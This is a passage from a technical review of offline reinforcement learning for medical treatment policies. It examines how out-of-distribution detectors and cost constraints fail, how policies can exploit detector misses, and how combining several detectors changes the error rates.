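A cost constraint catches common harms only if they are measured correctly in the records, so it doesn't solve the problem of the missing ultrasound scan. Suppose the hospital allows at most 15 percent of patients to become unstable. The rates estimated from the records are 9.6 percent after lowered support and 19 percent with unchanged support, so the constraint would accept lowering support for everyone and reject leaving it unchanged. Both decisions would be wrong, because the true rates are 32 percent after lowered support and 15 percent with unchanged support.

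### Unfamiliar cases that look familiar

The remaining failures come from the detector. For example, Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that generative models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of the kind they were trained on.

A bell curve with many inputs can produce a similar result. If 73 independent measurements, as many as in the heart-pump task, are each scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a typical patient lies about √73, or 8.5, units from the average patient, because small deviations add up. Yet the log-density is highest at the exact average, about 36.5 above its typical value, so an invented patient with 73 perfectly average readings would look more familiar than almost any real one.

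If a dynamics model smooths out the differences between patients, its predictions become more average. A guardian that scores predicted states then rates them as more familiar, whether or not they are right.

The GORMPO study by Tumay and colleagues shows how hard such failures are to diagnose. On the heart-pump data, all five density estimators were fairly good at separating recorded cases from noisy copies. Yet two of them, the VAE and the diffusion model, gave no penalties during policy training, and Tumay and colleagues conclude that they failed to steer the policy away from unsafe actions.

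The noise test was much easier than the detector's task in training because it shifted all the measurements along with the pump level, while a policy directly controls only the pump level. If all 73 inputs have the same scale, shifting each by half a standard deviation moves a case as far as changing the pump level alone by 4.3 standard deviations, so a detector can pass this test and still miss unusual pump levels.

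The zero penalties may mean that the imagined patients were ordinary, not that the detectors missed unfamiliar cases. The threshold flags about 1 percent of ordinary cases, and the penalty before weighting is at most 1, so the average penalty for ordinary patients would be at most about 0.01, which would look like zero on a graph. The other estimators did give penalties, but each was used to train a different policy. Scoring the same imagined patients with all five estimators would show whether the two with zero penalties had missed cases that the others flagged.

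### A hole in the middle of the data

MedGym's guarded CQL has a blind spot that follows directly from its formula. Wang and colleagues replaced the density estimate with the distance from the centre of the dataset, which is quicker to compute. The guardian flags a state-action pair if

distance from the centre > 0.5 × largest such distance in the data

Suppose eight recorded pairs lie on a circle with a radius of 1:

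```
          •
      •       •

    •     ×     •

      •       •
          •
```

The centre, marked ×, is one unit from every record. The largest distance in the data is 1, so the limit is 0.5. The guardian accepts the centre and everything within 0.5 units of it, a region with no data, and flags all eight records.

The rule can also flag most of the data when there is no hole. In the sepsis task, each pair has nine numbers, and the dataset for one patient has about 100 pairs. If the nine numbers followed independent bell curves, roughly three quarters of the pairs would lie beyond half the largest distance. In practice, MedGym changes the penalty smoothly around the threshold instead of switching it on all at once.

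Even so, guarded CQL stayed closer to the recorded pairs than CQL or DQN did. This suggests that the single-patient datasets had no large gap in the middle, which is plausible because each came from one patient under one nearly fixed policy. Pooling many patients makes gaps between groups more likely. This might partly explain why the guardian helped policies trained on 100 patients less, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

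### Searching for the detector's mistakes

Training favors actions with high Q-values, including unsupported actions with inflated Q-values that the guardian fails to flag. Researchers usually measure a detector's miss rate on randomly altered actions, which aren't selected for high Q-values.

Suppose 50 unsupported actions appear better than the best supported one, and the guardian has a 1 percent chance of missing each of them. If the misses are independent, at least one unsupported action will get through in about 39 percent of such states (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and the policy will then choose an unsupported action. With 500 such actions, the figure rises to more than 99 percent.

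A guardian tends to give similar actions similar scores, so its misses are not independent. Fifty nearly identical doses may give the policy effectively one chance to get past the guardian. But if the guardian misses one of them, it probably misses the whole group, which makes the error easier for the policy to find.

Guo and colleagues describe the same effect for predicted costs. Even if the errors average out to zero, choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost favours actions whose cost the network has underestimated. Their cautious cost estimate is meant to counter this.

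The closest measurement for novelty scores is the earlier test by Lu and colleagues, where the scores became less informative when policies exploited the dynamics model in halfcheetah, but not in hopper. But those policies had trained without a penalty, so they had no incentive to avoid high novelty scores. A more direct test would train policies against a guardian in a simulator, then compare the guardian's miss rates on the policies' chosen actions and on random actions.

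### Combining detectors

A second detector can catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10 percent of unsupported actions and their errors are independent, only 1 percent get past both. In the example with 50 attractive actions, this lowers the chance that at least one gets through from more than 99 percent to about 39 percent. If both detectors miss the same actions, the second adds no protection. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 1 percent of supported actions can also flag up to 2 percent together.

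Detectors that work differently are more likely to make different mistakes. A density estimate can flag an action whose outcome five dynamics models all predict wrongly in the same way. Disagreement among the models can reveal unreliable predictions at a point the density estimate wrongly treats as familiar.

Tumay and colleagues tested such a combination by adding density guardians to MOBILE, which already penalises disagreement between models. Besides the tests on thinned-out data, they tried three density estimators on the full "medium" datasets for three robots. The score rose in five of the nine cases and fell in four, including all three on hopper. The comparison scores for MOBILE alone came from its original paper, so small differences mean little. The scores also don't measure how many unsupported actions the density guardians caught.

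CPQ, one of the methods in the DRCORL comparison, assigns high costs to both unfamiliar and unsafe actions. It met the cost limit on three of the four robots, but on ant its reward was lower than that of the worst recorded episode, and on walker2d it was only slightly higher. On halfcheetah, the fourth robot, its cost was almost 15 times the limit.
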